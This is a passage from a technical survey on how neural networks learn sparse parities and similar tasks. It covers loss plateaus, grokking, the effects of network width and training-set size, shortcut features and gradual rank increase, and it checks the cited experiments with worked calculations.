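They tracked the gap during training only for a single sine unit. In ten runs, the gap started positive but somewhat smaller than a majority vote's, and then grew. Their proofs don't explain this growth, but one can calculate it directly for a sine unit.

Suppose the unit outputs sin(w·x) and k is 3. With the correlation loss, the size of the gradient on a relevant weight is the product of sin(w) for the other two relevant bits and cos(w) for all remaining bits. The correlation between the unit's output and the label contains sin(w) for all three relevant bits, so it has one more small factor. The table gives these sizes for 15 input bits when every irrelevant weight is 0.1.

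| each relevant weight | gradient on a relevant weight | gradient on an irrelevant weight | correlation of output with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| 0.3 | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.010 | 0.10 |

The gradient on the relevant weights grows as those weights grow, so their growth accelerates. At the start, the output's correlation with the label is only a tenth of the gradient on a relevant weight. A test on 8,192 examples estimates that correlation with an error of about 0.004, which is too large to detect a correlation of 0.0009. The gradient signal is also weak on any one batch, but it accumulates in the weights over many steps, while each point on a loss curve reflects only the output at that step.

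### Networks without a plateau

Some networks learned without a plateau. In networks of 100 or 1,000 units that output zᵏ, the error fell steadily from the start, and it fell faster in wider networks and with larger batches. ReLU networks had plateaus at every batch size. Barak and colleagues left the reason for the difference open.

A z³ network with 50 inputs and 1,000 units has about 51,000 weights, more than the 19,600 three-bit parities, so it might improve steadily in part because it behaves somewhat like a linear method. That can't be the whole explanation, since a ReLU network of the same size has as many weights and still plateaus. The z³ network's steady improvement shows that learning uniform parity doesn't have to produce a flat error curve. As with the weighted vote described earlier, a network can improve by depending weakly on all the relevant bits at once.

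Some ReLU networks improved in several steps instead of one jump. Barak and colleagues attribute this to different hidden units finding the relevant bits at different times.

The exponent for the growth of training time also became higher at larger n. Random guessing among sets of k bits would not produce such a change, so Barak and colleagues count it as further evidence against random search. The change also means we can't extrapolate the favorable scaling on small problems to larger ones.

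They suggest that the weights drift before training has averaged enough examples to identify the relevant bits, and that this drift changes the gradient being estimated. The constant learning rate may contribute. In the leap analysis described earlier, the appropriate step size shrinks as n^(−k/2), so for k = 3 it falls by a factor of about five between 30 and 90 bits. A rate that works on short inputs would then be too high for longer ones.

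### Measurements since 2025

Later experiments support the general picture, though few follow the relevant weights through training on parity. cybertronai recorded the sum of the absolute weight changes as the network made repeated passes over a small training set.

| pass over the data | total weight movement | test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 241 | not given |
| 30 | 3,109 | about 59% |
| 43 | 3,830 | just over 90% |
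| 52 | 4,149 | 99% |

Three quarters of the weights' total movement took place while accuracy was still below 60%. The weights moved by about 99 per pass up to pass 30 and by about 35 per pass after pass 43. The total includes the movement of irrelevant weights and any memorization of the training examples, so without a run on random labels for comparison, we can't tell how much of the early movement was useful.

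In 2025, *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* reported that changing only the first layer's gradient shortened the long plateau seen in ordinary training on sparse parities. This fits the idea that the plateau lasts until the first layer finds the relevant bits.

Outside parity, *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) examined networks trained to imitate another network. Training used polar updates, which keep the directions in a gradient matrix but give each the same step size. The first-layer weights continued to align with the correct directions over thousands of steps on the plateau, sometimes even while the loss rose. By freezing later layers, the experimenters could change the timing of the drop in loss separately from the timing of feature learning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between two curves, but it concerns a different task and update rule.

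*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a small Transformer that learned to compute sums over a moving window of its input. The model's attention, which selects the positions to use, shifted gradually toward the correct ones before the loss suddenly dropped.

### Predicting when each term appears

A theory of the plateau should also predict how long it lasts. Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, try to predict this with a few differential equations. They study MLPs (fully connected networks) with one hidden layer. The inputs are Gaussian, with a different variance for each coordinate, and the targets are products of a few coordinates, or sums of such products, rescaled to have variance 1.

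The equations replace the whole first layer with one number aᵢ per coordinate, which represents how strongly the network responds to it. For each product in the target, there is also an output weight b. If the target is a single product of k coordinates, the loss is

½(1 − c·b·a₁a₂…aₖ)²,

and gradient descent changes b and the aᵢ to reduce it. The constant c depends on the activation function and contains the square root of each coordinate's variance. At the start, b is 0 and each aᵢ is 1/√n. Since b grows at a rate of c·a₁a₂…aₖ, a product of many small numbers leads to a long plateau.

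Turnbull and colleagues derive formulas for when the network learns the target, with time measured as the learning rate times the number of steps. The table applies these formulas to 100 inputs, assuming that each target coordinate has a variance of 0.01 and that the activation function contributes a factor of 1.

| coordinates in the product | predicted learning time |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 40 |
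| 2 | about 1,600 |
| 3 | about 100,000 |
| 4 | about 8 million |

The equations therefore predict that networks learn products of fewer coordinates first and, among products with the same number of coordinates, those whose coordinates vary more. They also predict small differences. For example, a network should learn the square of a coordinate √2 times faster than a product of two coordinates with the same variance.

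Turnbull and colleagues tested these predictions on networks with 100 inputs and 8,192 hidden units. The learning times matched the predictions very well for single coordinates and slightly less well for quadratic targets with high-variance coordinates. They left out products of three or more coordinates because the predicted training times were too long.

The equations also roughly predicted the timing of the successive drops in loss for x₁ + x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, each tested with one random initialization. However, these drops appeared only when the input variances were extremely unequal; in the two-term case, the first coordinate's variance was about 1,000 times the second's. So the clear order of learning came from the input variances as well as the structure of the target.

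The good fit is surprising because the equations don't follow from a rigorous approximation. They assume that all hidden units behave alike, and they become less accurate when some units behave differently. When the target was a sum of two squared coordinates, a group of about 500 units became far more active than the rest, and the loss fell earlier than the equations predicted.

That limitation could matter for parity. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025) measured the first-layer weights along a relevant direction in two-layer ReLU networks trained on parity and found that a few units specialized in that direction. The equations also predict that ReLU units without biases can't learn a product of three different coordinates, because of the same kind of symmetry that makes biases necessary for parities with odd k.

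Turnbull and colleagues didn't test uniform bits, and a sparse parity of three or more bits is like the products they left out. Their results make it more plausible that a few slowly growing quantities determine the length of a plateau, but we can't yet use them to predict that length for parity.

### How far the experiments reach beyond the proofs

*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), a study of modular addition, lists sparse parity with fresh examples among the problems where hidden progress has been proved. For three or more bits, however, that proof is for the product network, and the evidence for ordinary ReLU networks comes from experiments.

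In practice, the networks needed fewer examples than the theory suggests. For 4 relevant bits out of 30, the two-layer theorem requires a batch of roughly nᵏ = 810,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The networks that trained on one example per step saw at most 100,000 examples in total. Even for a single majority unit with 31 inputs, it takes about 410,000 examples for the typical sampling error in the first gradient to fall to half the Fourier gap. Networks might need fewer examples because the gap grows during training, or because some of their units start with unusually favorable weights, but the experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

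The experiments also can't confirm how training time grows for large n. Even the number of possible four-bit sets, which grows like n⁴ for large n, doesn't yet follow that power law at these sizes. It grows 130-fold between 10 and 30 bits, while n⁴ grows 81-fold.

Several kinds of initial weights work at k = 4, but they may not remain interchangeable as k grows. Results by Shoshani and Shamir and by Abbe and colleagues show that the product of all the bits is learnable from random-sign initial weights but not from Gaussian ones. With only two to four relevant bits, the signal is still large enough for an experiment to succeed with either choice.

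## Experiments on network width and on small training sets

When every training step uses fresh examples, the amount of data grows with training time. Reusing a fixed training set lets the two vary separately, and the number of hidden units affects each differently. In 2022, Barak and colleagues found that on parities of 3 bits out of 40, wider networks learned faster only up to a point. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, found that extra units kept reducing the number of examples needed, in networks of up to 100,000 hidden units.

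### Units that start with the right bits

The theory behind the second finding relies on sparse initial weights. Each hidden unit starts with a weight of 1 on s randomly chosen input bits and 0 on the rest, although training can change all of these weights. A unit whose s bits include all k relevant ones has a larger Fourier gap than a unit that gives all n bits equal weight.

Suppose that 4 of 100 bits are relevant. A unit that starts with 17 inputs has about a 1 in 1,650 chance of including all four, so a network with several thousand such units will probably contain a few that do. For those few, the typical sampling error falls to half the Fourier gap at about 79,000 examples, compared with about 13 million for a unit that starts with equal weights on 101 bits.

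Edelman and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network of this kind reaches a loss of ε with probability 99%. Leaving out constants that depend only on k, it needs:

- a width of (n/s)ᵏ;
- a training set of (s/k)^(k−1)·n²·log n examples;
- 1/ε² training steps.

The theorem requires an even k and an odd s, and both s and n must be at least a constant times 1/ε². If s is a fixed fraction of n, the width doesn't depend on n, but the training set must grow roughly as n^(k+1), as in Barak and colleagues' theorem. If s stays fixed as n grows, roughly n^2 examples are enough, but the width grows as n^k. The factor n^2 comes from sampling errors on irrelevant weights, and setting small gradient entries to zero would remove it.

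Halving s multiplies the width by 2ᵏ but divides the number of examples by only 2^(k−1), a slightly unfavorable tradeoff. Singh and colleagues' later construction avoids the extra factor of 2 because its units only have to locate relevant bits, and a unit that receives k − 1 of them can locate the last one. In Edelman and colleagues' proof, the same units must also compute the parity, so each useful unit has to start with all k relevant bits.

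The first gradient step replaces the initial weights, as in the earlier layer-by-layer proofs, and also turns off the units that lack relevant bits. With exact gradients, a unit that lacks one relevant bit ends up with weight on that bit alone, and a unit that lacks two or more ends up with zero weights. The biases are negative enough that neither kind activates again. The printed list of biases is one value too short to build the parity, and is empty for k = 2, but adding the next value in the sequence fixes this.

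A unit can also start with only some of the relevant bits. Suppose the label is x₁x₂x₃x₄ and a unit has a weight of 1 on x₁ and x₂ and tiny equal weights on everything else. When x₁ and x₂ agree, they alone determine whether the unit is on. When they disagree, they cancel, and the majority of the other bits determines whether it is on. On those inputs x₁x₂ is −1, so the label is −x₃x₄, which in effect reduces the unit's problem from a parity of four bits to a parity of two. With 100 inputs, the unit's gradient on x₃ is about 0.02 in size, compared with 0.0004 for a unit with equal weights, so detecting the gradient takes about 2,500 times fewer examples. About 1 unit in 825 starts with two of the four relevant bits.

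For even s below k, the theorem gives a width of about (n/k)^s and a training set of about (n/k)^(k−s−1) examples. However, it shows only that some subset of the units can approximate the parity after one step. Edelman and colleagues could not prove that further training removes the units whose large initial weights are on irrelevant bits.

### Two hundred thousand training runs

Their experiments used more ordinary training. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on parities of 3 or 4 bits out of 50 to 300, with training sets of 100 to a million examples and widths of 10 to 100,000. Each unit started with either the usual dense random weights or just two nonzero weights, which had worked best in smaller tests. They ran each combination 50 times, for about 200,000 runs in total, and counted a run as successful if the error on new examples fell to 10% or less within 100,000 steps.

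Widening the network almost always raised the success rate or left it unchanged. In one of the exceptions, for parities of 4 bits out of 100 and 2,000 training examples, the success rate fell from 98% to 96% at a larger width, which is within chance variation. This case is also an example of how a small training set was sometimes enough, even though there are 3.9 million possible sets of 4 bits. Each run could reuse its 2,000 examples up to 1,600 times.

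Sparse initial weights helped further, especially on long inputs where dense weights failed. Edelman and colleagues don't fully understand why two nonzero weights work best. The theorems require k to be even, so they don't cover the three-bit parities in the experiments.

They tested the idea of lucky units more directly on a parity of 5 bits out of 50, using fresh examples and a network with 100 units. After training, they kept only the five units with the largest weights, reset those weights to their initial values and trained the units again. The five units learned quickly, while most sets of five units with new random weights did not. This can't be because all five started with both of their nonzero weights on relevant bits. On average, fewer than one unit in 100 would start that way, so at least some of the five must have started with one relevant bit or none.

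For reasons that remain unexplained, adding training examples at some widths made the network succeed, then fail, then succeed again. The training set sizes at which this happened depended on the strength of weight decay.

### Tabular data

Edelman and colleagues tested whether the same changes help on real data, using tables of measurements such as credit records. Such data resemble sparse parity in some ways, since many columns may be irrelevant and the label can change abruptly with the values of a few others. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, often do better than neural networks on such data.

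They compared networks of one to three hidden layers with random forests on 16 classification tasks, choosing the best settings for each method. Counting the tasks on which each had the lower median error gives the following:

| training data used | networks better | forests better | equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 1% | 2 | 14 | 0 |

Many of the differences in error between the networks and the random forests are less than one percentage point, but a few are large. On a forest cover data set, the network's error was 6.3%, compared with 19.1% for the random forest. Greater width and, on some tasks, sparse initial weights improved the networks most when data were scarce. These changes narrowed the gap, but random forests still had their clearest lead when data were scarce.

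### Saving time and saving data

The two findings about width are compatible because one concerns the amount of data and the other concerns training time. On a small training set, an average unit may never separate the signal from accidental patterns, so whether the network succeeds at all can depend on having a lucky unit. With unlimited fresh examples, an average unit eventually learns the signal, and a lucky one only learns it sooner.

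How much sooner depends on the initial weights. In Barak and colleagues' product network, the time to learn three relevant bits is roughly one over the cube root of the product of their initial weights. If these weights are uniformly random between −c and c, the fastest possible unit is only two or three times faster than a typical one. Once a network is wide enough to contain a unit close to that limit, adding more units saves little time. The product network is a rough analogy for a ReLU network, but it suggests why the benefit of width levels off.

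Edelman and colleagues found that wider networks also needed fewer steps, so the distinction between time and data doesn't explain everything. But they measured this on fixed training sets. When a set was barely large enough, training took much longer, so any change that reduced the data requirement could also save time. Barak and colleagues found that the benefit of width levels off, but extra width need not ever become harmful.

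### Memorizing first

The long training runs on barely sufficient data are cases of grokking. The network classifies all the training examples correctly while it still does no better than chance on new ones, and much later its accuracy on new examples suddenly rises. Barak and colleagues reported this in 2022 for networks trained on small samples of parity data.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied which units were responsible for the network's predictions before and after the jump. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units on a parity of 3 bits out of 40, using 1,000 examples, the hinge loss and weight decay. To count the units that mattered, they removed those with the smallest incoming weights for as long as the network's predictions stayed the same.

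Before the jump, the predictions depended on a large part of the network. Afterwards, six units were enough in three of the five runs and eight in the other two. These units' incoming weights grew rapidly around the time of the jump, while those of most other units decayed toward zero. On new examples, these units alone came to reproduce the whole network's predictions, while the rest of the network matched those predictions less and less. Merrill and colleagues describe this as a competition between a dense subnetwork that fits the training set and a sparse one that computes the parity. They saw the same pattern with weaker weight decay and with four relevant bits.

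Memorizing is easy for a network of this size. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a linear classifier with N features can typically fit random labels on up to about 2N examples. The output weights form a linear classifier on the 1,000 hidden units, so they could fit 1,000 examples even if the first layer stayed random.

Eight units can compute a three-bit parity if each detects one of the eight patterns of the relevant bits, and Merrill and colleagues found a variant that needs six. They inferred only from the number of units that the final subnetworks might work this way, and did not check what each unit computes. The zigzag construction needs just four units, counting the constant, so training did not find the smallest solution.

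Later work suggests that the training method partly determines how many units remain in use. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) studies modular addition, in which a network predicts the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. Ordinary training spread the solution over the equivalent of 154 of the 256 units in the first hidden layer. Rescaling the gradients to the same size for every unit raised this to the equivalent of 254 units. The network still computed its answers in the same way, but its accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

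Sager and colleagues explain that a unit stays in use if its gradient is large enough to offset weight decay. In ordinary training, nearly all units were in use when the network first fitted the training set, and the number fell during the delay, which matches Merrill and colleagues' account. Rescaling also spread the solution over more units on sparse parity, but their parity networks generalized without a delay, so the number of units used can change without grokking.

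### Equalizing the speed of learning

If some useful weight changes are merely slow, speeding them up should shorten the delay. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (October 2025) tests this. Ordinary gradient descent moves fastest in the directions where a layer's gradient is largest. The new method gives every direction the same step size, like the polar updates described earlier.

The paper explains the idea with a linear classifier that has two input features. Only the first determines the label, and the second varies very little. If the classifier starts with a large weight on the second feature, it soon fits the training examples, which lie well away from the true boundary. It still misclassifies test points close to the boundary until the unwanted weight has decayed. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a variance of 0.001 for the second feature, that weight takes about 10,000 steps to shrink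 by a factor of e. Equalizing the speeds cuts this to about 10 steps.

The plateau on sparse parity was shorter in all three of the paper's tests, which supports the view that some directions of change are useful but slow. The two-feature example, though, is a poor model of parity. Its delay comes from unlearning a bad initial weight on a feature the classifier already has, while a parity network has to build its features. And since the method speeds up every slow direction at once, its success doesn't show which of them caused the delay.

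### The hidden layer and the output layer

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) asked whether the hidden layer improves during the delay or only when accuracy jumps. They studied modular addition, combining permutations, and a parity of 3 bits out of 40. Their two-layer parity network had 1,000 hidden units and grokked when trained on 1,200 examples.

To measure the quality of the hidden layer's output without relying on the trained output weights, they projected that output onto random subspaces. They estimated how many dimensions a linear classifier needs to separate a sample of examples by label. A smaller number means the hidden layer has separated the classes more robustly.

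This number fell gradually, starting well before accuracy on new examples began to rise. Across the tasks and architectures, 20% to 80% of the total fall came before that rise when measured on training examples, and 5% to 50% when measured on new ones. The measurements on new examples are better evidence of useful features, because memorizing also helps to separate the training examples. At the low end of their range, nearly all the improvement came during or after the jump in accuracy.

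Chou and colleagues conclude that the hidden layer learns slowly throughout, while the output layer quickly adapts to the training set. Their evidence about the output layer is a measure of how well the hidden features match the labels, which indicates how fast new output weights would learn from those features. During the delay, the match was much better on training examples than on new ones. But the measure doesn't include the actual output weights. The difference therefore also shows that the hidden features were biased toward the training set, so the bias may not lie mainly in the output layer.

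The difference was much smaller in networks that didn't grok. For parity, this comparison used 5,000 examples instead of 1,200, because 1,000 random features normally couldn't memorize that many. It also used a different output scale and learning rate. The results are more consistent for two-layer parity networks than for transformers, where only one of three runs grokked.

These findings partly support the idea that the network learns features first and then learns to use them. Useful features begin to form before the network generalizes. But the output layer first learns to use whatever features fit the training set, and later has to switch to the ones that compute the parity. In most cases, much of the improvement in the features also comes after accuracy on new examples has begun to rise, so the two processes overlap.

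Merrill and colleagues' measurements don't rule out an early start, even though the units that eventually took over had about the same average weight norm as the others until shortly before the jump. The norm combines all of a unit's weights, so it can hide growth in a few of them. If a unit has 40 weights of 0.1 and three of them double, the norm rises by only about 11%. The relevant weights could therefore grow for a long time without noticeably changing the norm, especially if weight decay is shrinking the others.

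### What memorization changes

When every batch is new, chance patterns in one batch do not carry over to the next. The output layer therefore has nothing lasting to fit until the first layer has found the relevant bits. Until then, the error stays high and every example keeps contributing to the gradient, so the signal for the relevant bits can build up throughout the plateau.

Accidental patterns in a fixed training set persist throughout training, so the network can fit them. Under the hinge loss, an example stops contributing to the gradient once its loss reaches zero. A network that has memorized its training set therefore loses most of the gradient that would move the first layer's weights toward the relevant bits. Singh and colleagues suggested that this is also why, in their experiments, extra width eventually stopped helping networks succeed sooner on new data.

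Weight decay can restart learning. With Merrill and colleagues' learning rate and decay strength, a weight that receives no gradient halves about every 700 steps in the usual implementation (roughly 22 passes through their training set). As the weights shrink, the loss on some examples rises above zero, and those examples contribute to the gradient again. Units that compute the parity can correct all of them at once, while units that memorize need separate adjustments for different examples. Varma and colleagues explained grokking similarly in 2023, proposing that weight decay favors the solution that produces the same outputs with smaller weights.

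This can't be the only cause of grokking. Chou and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which a network grokked modular addition without weight decay, while its weights grew. For parity, Merrill and colleagues varied the strength of weight decay but did not report runs without it, so it is still unclear how much the switch depends on weight decay.

Memorization also complicates the claim that networks learn through simpler solutions, each of which lowers the loss. On a small training set, the network first memorizes the examples, which brings the training loss close to zero. But this earlier solution is no better than guessing on new examples, and it can slow the search for the relevant bits because it leaves little training error for gradient descent to reduce.

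## Evidence on gradual learning in deep networks

The idea that deep networks learn gradually combines three claims. The first is that networks learn simple predictors before complex ones. The second is that features a network learns early become parts of its later solution. The third and strongest is that a network will not learn a function unless it can approach that function through steps that are useful in themselves. The first claim can be true without the second, because a network could learn a simple predictor first and then build the final solution from something else.

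The parity results mainly address whether gradual learning is necessary. On uniform inputs, parity has no simpler predictor for a network to learn first, so these results can't show the order in which networks learn predictors. Staircase functions do contain simpler parts, and the proofs support the claim that networks learn these parts first and reuse them to learn the rest. However, the proofs only cover targets designed to have such steps, and experiments are needed to find out whether images and text have similar ones.

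### A linear classifier comes first

*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) introduces a measure of how much of a network's performance a linear classifier explains. Accuracy alone cannot show this, because a network and a linear classifier that are both right 75% of the time might be right about quite different examples. The measure uses mutual information, the number of bits that a prediction provides about the label. For two equally common labels and balanced errors, that is 0 for a random guess, 0.19 at 75% accuracy and 1 for a perfect classifier. The measure equals the information in the network's prediction minus the information it would still add if the linear classifier's prediction were already known.

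They trained ordinary networks on four yes-or-no tasks and applied the measure when the network first matched the linear classifier's accuracy. For comparison, they replaced the linear classifier with a classifier that was equally accurate but made its mistakes at random.

| task | accuracy of linear classifier | share it explains | share the random one explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits: 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
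| CIFAR-10 images: animal or object | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 images: first or last five classes | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| sign of a linear function plus a sine wave | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

The paper's main text assigns the second row's figures to the third task, but its appendix gives the values above. The appendix must be right, because two classifiers that are each correct 58% of the time and make independent errors share only about 3% of their information.

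The last column is high for digits because two very accurate classifiers must agree on most examples, so digits provide the weakest evidence for a linear phase. The gap is widest for the third task, but many linear classifiers do about equally well on it, so Nakkiran and colleagues trained theirs to copy the network's own predictions at that point in training. This shows that the network was behaving almost linearly, but it also gives the linear classifier an advantage it doesn't have in the other rows. The linear phase on this task is also short. A classifier that is right 58% of the time provides about 0.02 bits of information about the label, compared with 0.53 bits at 90% accuracy.

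To look beyond linear predictors, Nakkiran and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on the third task to over 90% accuracy. They compared it with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers trained to reproduce its final predictions. Each smaller network explained 68% to 72% of the large one's performance when the two were equally accurate, while random classifiers of the same accuracy explained 20% to 40%. The phases were less distinct for four and six layers than for two. They suggest that the number of layers may be an imperfect measure of simplicity, and they leave open which measure is right.

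They also report that the network "retains" the linear classifier: for the rest of training, the classifier explains as much of the network's performance as it could, even after the network has fitted every training example. This is weaker evidence of reuse than it sounds, because a perfect network would get the maximum score however it worked. Its output already gives the correct label, so the linear classifier's guess adds no information. The score is informative only while the network still makes mistakes on new examples, and it doesn't show whether the same hidden units are responsible.

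A linear classifier beats guessing on all four tasks, and the researchers designed the last task so that one would. The experiments can therefore show which of several available predictors a network learns first, but not what happens when no simple predictor is available.

### The order in which language models acquire skills

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracks how nine language models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, perform on a set of simple tasks during training. A given skill appeared at different times in different models, but the order in which skills appeared was similar across families. Composite skills tended to appear after the simpler skills they combine. The paper calls this the implicit curriculum hypothesis and argues that training has more structure than the loss curve shows.

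These measurements come from real language models, so they are better evidence than any toy problem about the order in which skills appear. They are less informative about whether later skills reuse earlier ones. A model that can't copy a word will fail any test that requires it to copy a word and then change it, so some of the order follows from how the tests are built. A harder skill might also appear later just because it requires more examples, even if it doesn't build on the easier one.

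Changing what a model learns first is a more direct test. *Logic Before Language* (2026) compares ordinary training on text with training that starts with a phase of symbolic data. All four models then trained on natural language, up to about 109 billion tokens (pieces of words). The table gives their average accuracy on 17 tasks and their final perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is in effect choosing among.

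| first phase | final perplexity | average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 11.183 | 77.3% |
| "Alg" data | 11.088 | 76.8% |
| "Formal" data | 11.074 | 80.3% |
| "Logic" data (formal derivations) | 11.074 | 87.4% |

The last two models have the same perplexity, but their accuracy differs by seven percentage points. The "Alg" phase lowered perplexity almost as much but didn't improve average accuracy. So the overall loss shows little about which skills a model has acquired, much as the loss on parity shows little about what the weights have learned.

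The result also suggests that what a model learns from formal derivations carries over to later skills. However, the experimenters supplied the early phase, much as Cornacchia and Mossel supplied a curriculum of biased inputs for parity, so the result doesn't show that a model trained on ordinary text finds such intermediate steps by itself.

### Weight changes that grow in rank

In *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023) also looked for stages in the weights. They studied the matrices in a transformer's attention heads, which determine what information moves between positions in the input. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts. They found that the change in the weights from their initial values has low rank at first and increases in rank during training.

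The theorem covers a simplified transformer with diagonal weight matrices, in which only the attention weights are trained. Each entry that matters is then a product u·v of two trainable numbers that start small, at about α. The gradient makes u grow at a rate proportional to v, and v at a rate proportional to u, so both grow exponentially.

Suppose α is one millionth and two entries have growth rates of 1 and 0.5. The numbers in the faster entry reach a size of 1 after about 13.8 units of time. Those in the slower entry have reached only 0.001 by then, so their product is only one millionth. Smaller starting weights widen this gap. The loss stays on a plateau while the fastest entry grows, then falls quickly as that entry settles at a useful value. This changes the growth rates of the remaining entries, and the next stage begins. By the theorem, each stage takes time proportional to log(1/α)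 and activates at most one new entry.

Reuse could occur through changes in growth rates, because an active entry can speed up, slow down or stop the growth of another. The theorem doesn't determine which happens, and it even allows an entry active in one stage to return to zero in a later one.

The sequence of stages ends when every entry has a growth rate of zero. If the output depends only on the product of two inactive entries, both rates start at practically zero. With starting weights of 0.01 and a loss whose slope stays constant, these entries would need about 5,000 units of time to become large, whereas an entry with a growth rate of 1 would need about 5. A parity on uniform inputs is such a case, and the theorem describes only the plateau, not the learning that eventually follows.

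In more realistic experiments, Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained all the layers of two kinds of model with the Adam optimizer: vision transformers on image data sets, and the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They measured the stable rank of the weight changes, which is similar to rank but counts weak directions less. For example, a matrix with strengths of 3, 1 and 1 in three directions has rank 3 but a stable rank of only about 1.2. The stable rank generally rose during training but stayed low compared with that of the initial weights. The pattern was clearer when the initial weights were smaller, as the theory predicts, but it also appeared with initial weights of the usual size.

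These measurements are evidence that the weight changes gradually become more complex. They don't show what each new direction computes or whether it depends on the earlier ones. The rank would also rise if training added many unrelated low-rank changes.

### A misleading feature learned beside the true one

A feature learned early can also hinder later learning. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied networks trained on data where both a true feature and a simpler shortcut predict the label. In one task, the label is a parity of ten bits. The shortcut, a parity of four other bits, agrees with the label in a fraction λ of the examples, so at λ = 0.9 a network that learns only the shortcut is right 90% of the time. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with 100 hidden units on fresh examples.

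The shortcut delayed learning of the true feature, and the delay was longer when the shortcut was simpler or agreed with the label more often. Even a shortcut nearly as complex as the true feature slowed learning. As λ rose, training time changed little at first, then increased sharply beyond some threshold. Networks still learned the true feature eventually, even at λ = 0.99.

A shortcut can start with the stronger gradient even if it agrees with the label only slightly more than half the time. Its initial gradient equals that of an ordinary parity of the same size multiplied by 2λ − 1, where λ is the probability that the shortcut agrees with the label. With 101 inputs and initial weights of ±1, the gradient for a two-bit parity is about 100 times as large as for a four-bit one, so a two-bit shortcut would start with a stronger gradient than a four-bit parity whenever λ exceeds about 0.505.

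The delay comes from the logistic loss. Once the network has learned the shortcut as well as possible, it assigns probability λ to the shortcut's answer. The loss then has slope 1 − λ on the fraction λ of examples where the shortcut is right, and slope λ on the rest. The average slope is 2λ(1 − λ), compared with 1/2 at the start of training, so the gradient for the true feature is multiplied by 4λ(1 − λ). This factor is 0.96 at λ = 0.6, 0.36 at λ = 0.9 and 0.04 at λ = 0.99. Memorizing a small training set slows feature learning in a similar way, by reducing the error that would otherwise change the first layer.

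Qiu and colleagues examined the weights and found that the network learned the shortcut and the true feature in different hidden units, so the true feature didn't develop from the shortcut. Almost all the units that had learned the shortcut kept encoding it, while the weights of other units gradually concentrated on the bits of the true feature. In image tasks, the researchers retrained the output layer once to predict the shortcut and once to predict the true feature, and very few hidden units had large weights both times.

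Whether the shortcut persists depends on λ. At about 0.6, its weights faded as the network learned the true feature, but at high values they remained even after long training with regularization. Qiu and colleagues explain this with a formula for the loss of a network that has learned both features. The formula implies that if the network became infinitely confident in the true feature, the best weight on the shortcut would fall only by half, from log(λ/(1 − λ)) to half of that, although they write that it would fall to zero. At λ = 0.9 it would fall from 2.2 to 1.1, so keeping some weight on the shortcut still lowers the loss.

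Retraining only the output weights, on data in which the shortcut did not help predict the label, reduced the network's reliance on the shortcut. The improvement was greatest early in training. The hidden layer must therefore have contained useful information about the true feature before the network's predictions relied much on that feature, which is another form of hidden progress.

In these experiments, an early feature delays a later one and sometimes persists beside it. The experiments were unlikely to show the early feature helping, because the shortcut and the true feature share no bits. In a staircase function, the later terms include the early bits, and learning those bits first helps the network learn the later terms. Whether a network can reuse what it learned early seems to depend on whether the simple and complex solutions share parts.

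A network does not always finish learning one feature before it starts learning another. When Qiu and colleagues used staircase functions for both features, with up to 7 bits for the shortcut and 14 for the true feature, the network learned parts of both at the same time. Some methods for removing shortcuts assume that a network learns the shortcut first, and use its early mistakes to find the examples on which the shortcut fails. Those methods worked poorly on the staircase task.

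### Must a shallow network already do fairly well?

For deep networks, one version of the claim about necessity is precise enough to test. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, conjectured that if shallow networks can barely beat guessing on a task, with error exponentially close to 1/2, then gradient-based training will fail on it even with a deep network that can represent the solution.

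They proved this for a family of tasks based on the Cantor set. The construction removes the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for n levels. Points in the remaining pieces are positive examples, and points in the gaps are negative. A deep network can represent this rule with about two layers per level and ten units per layer, because it can fold the pieces on top of one another and treat them all alike. A shallow network needs a number of units that grows exponentially with n.

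The usefulness of a partial solution depends on which gaps the negative examples come from. Suppose there are five levels and the negative examples come equally from all of them. Then knowing only the largest gap gives 60% accuracy, knowing the first two levels gives 70%, and so on. If every negative example comes from the smallest gaps, knowing all the larger ones gives only 50% accuracy.

In the second case, with enough levels, the gradient at the start of training is probably zero. A ReLU network is linear except where its units switch on or off. After many levels, the remaining pieces cover so little of the interval that the switching points set by the random initial weights probably all fall outside them. The network is then linear on each piece. The negative examples in a piece lie in its middle third and the positive ones in its outer thirds, so both have the same average position,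 and any linear function has the same average over both.

For a network with five layers of 100 units, the bound requires about 36 levels for a 90% chance that the argument applies. The pieces would then be narrower than 10⁻¹⁷, too narrow to resolve near 1 in double precision. The theorem also covers only the exact gradient at the starting point. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that noisy gradient steps would be unlikely to help because the loss is flat almost everywhere, but they don't prove this for a whole training run.

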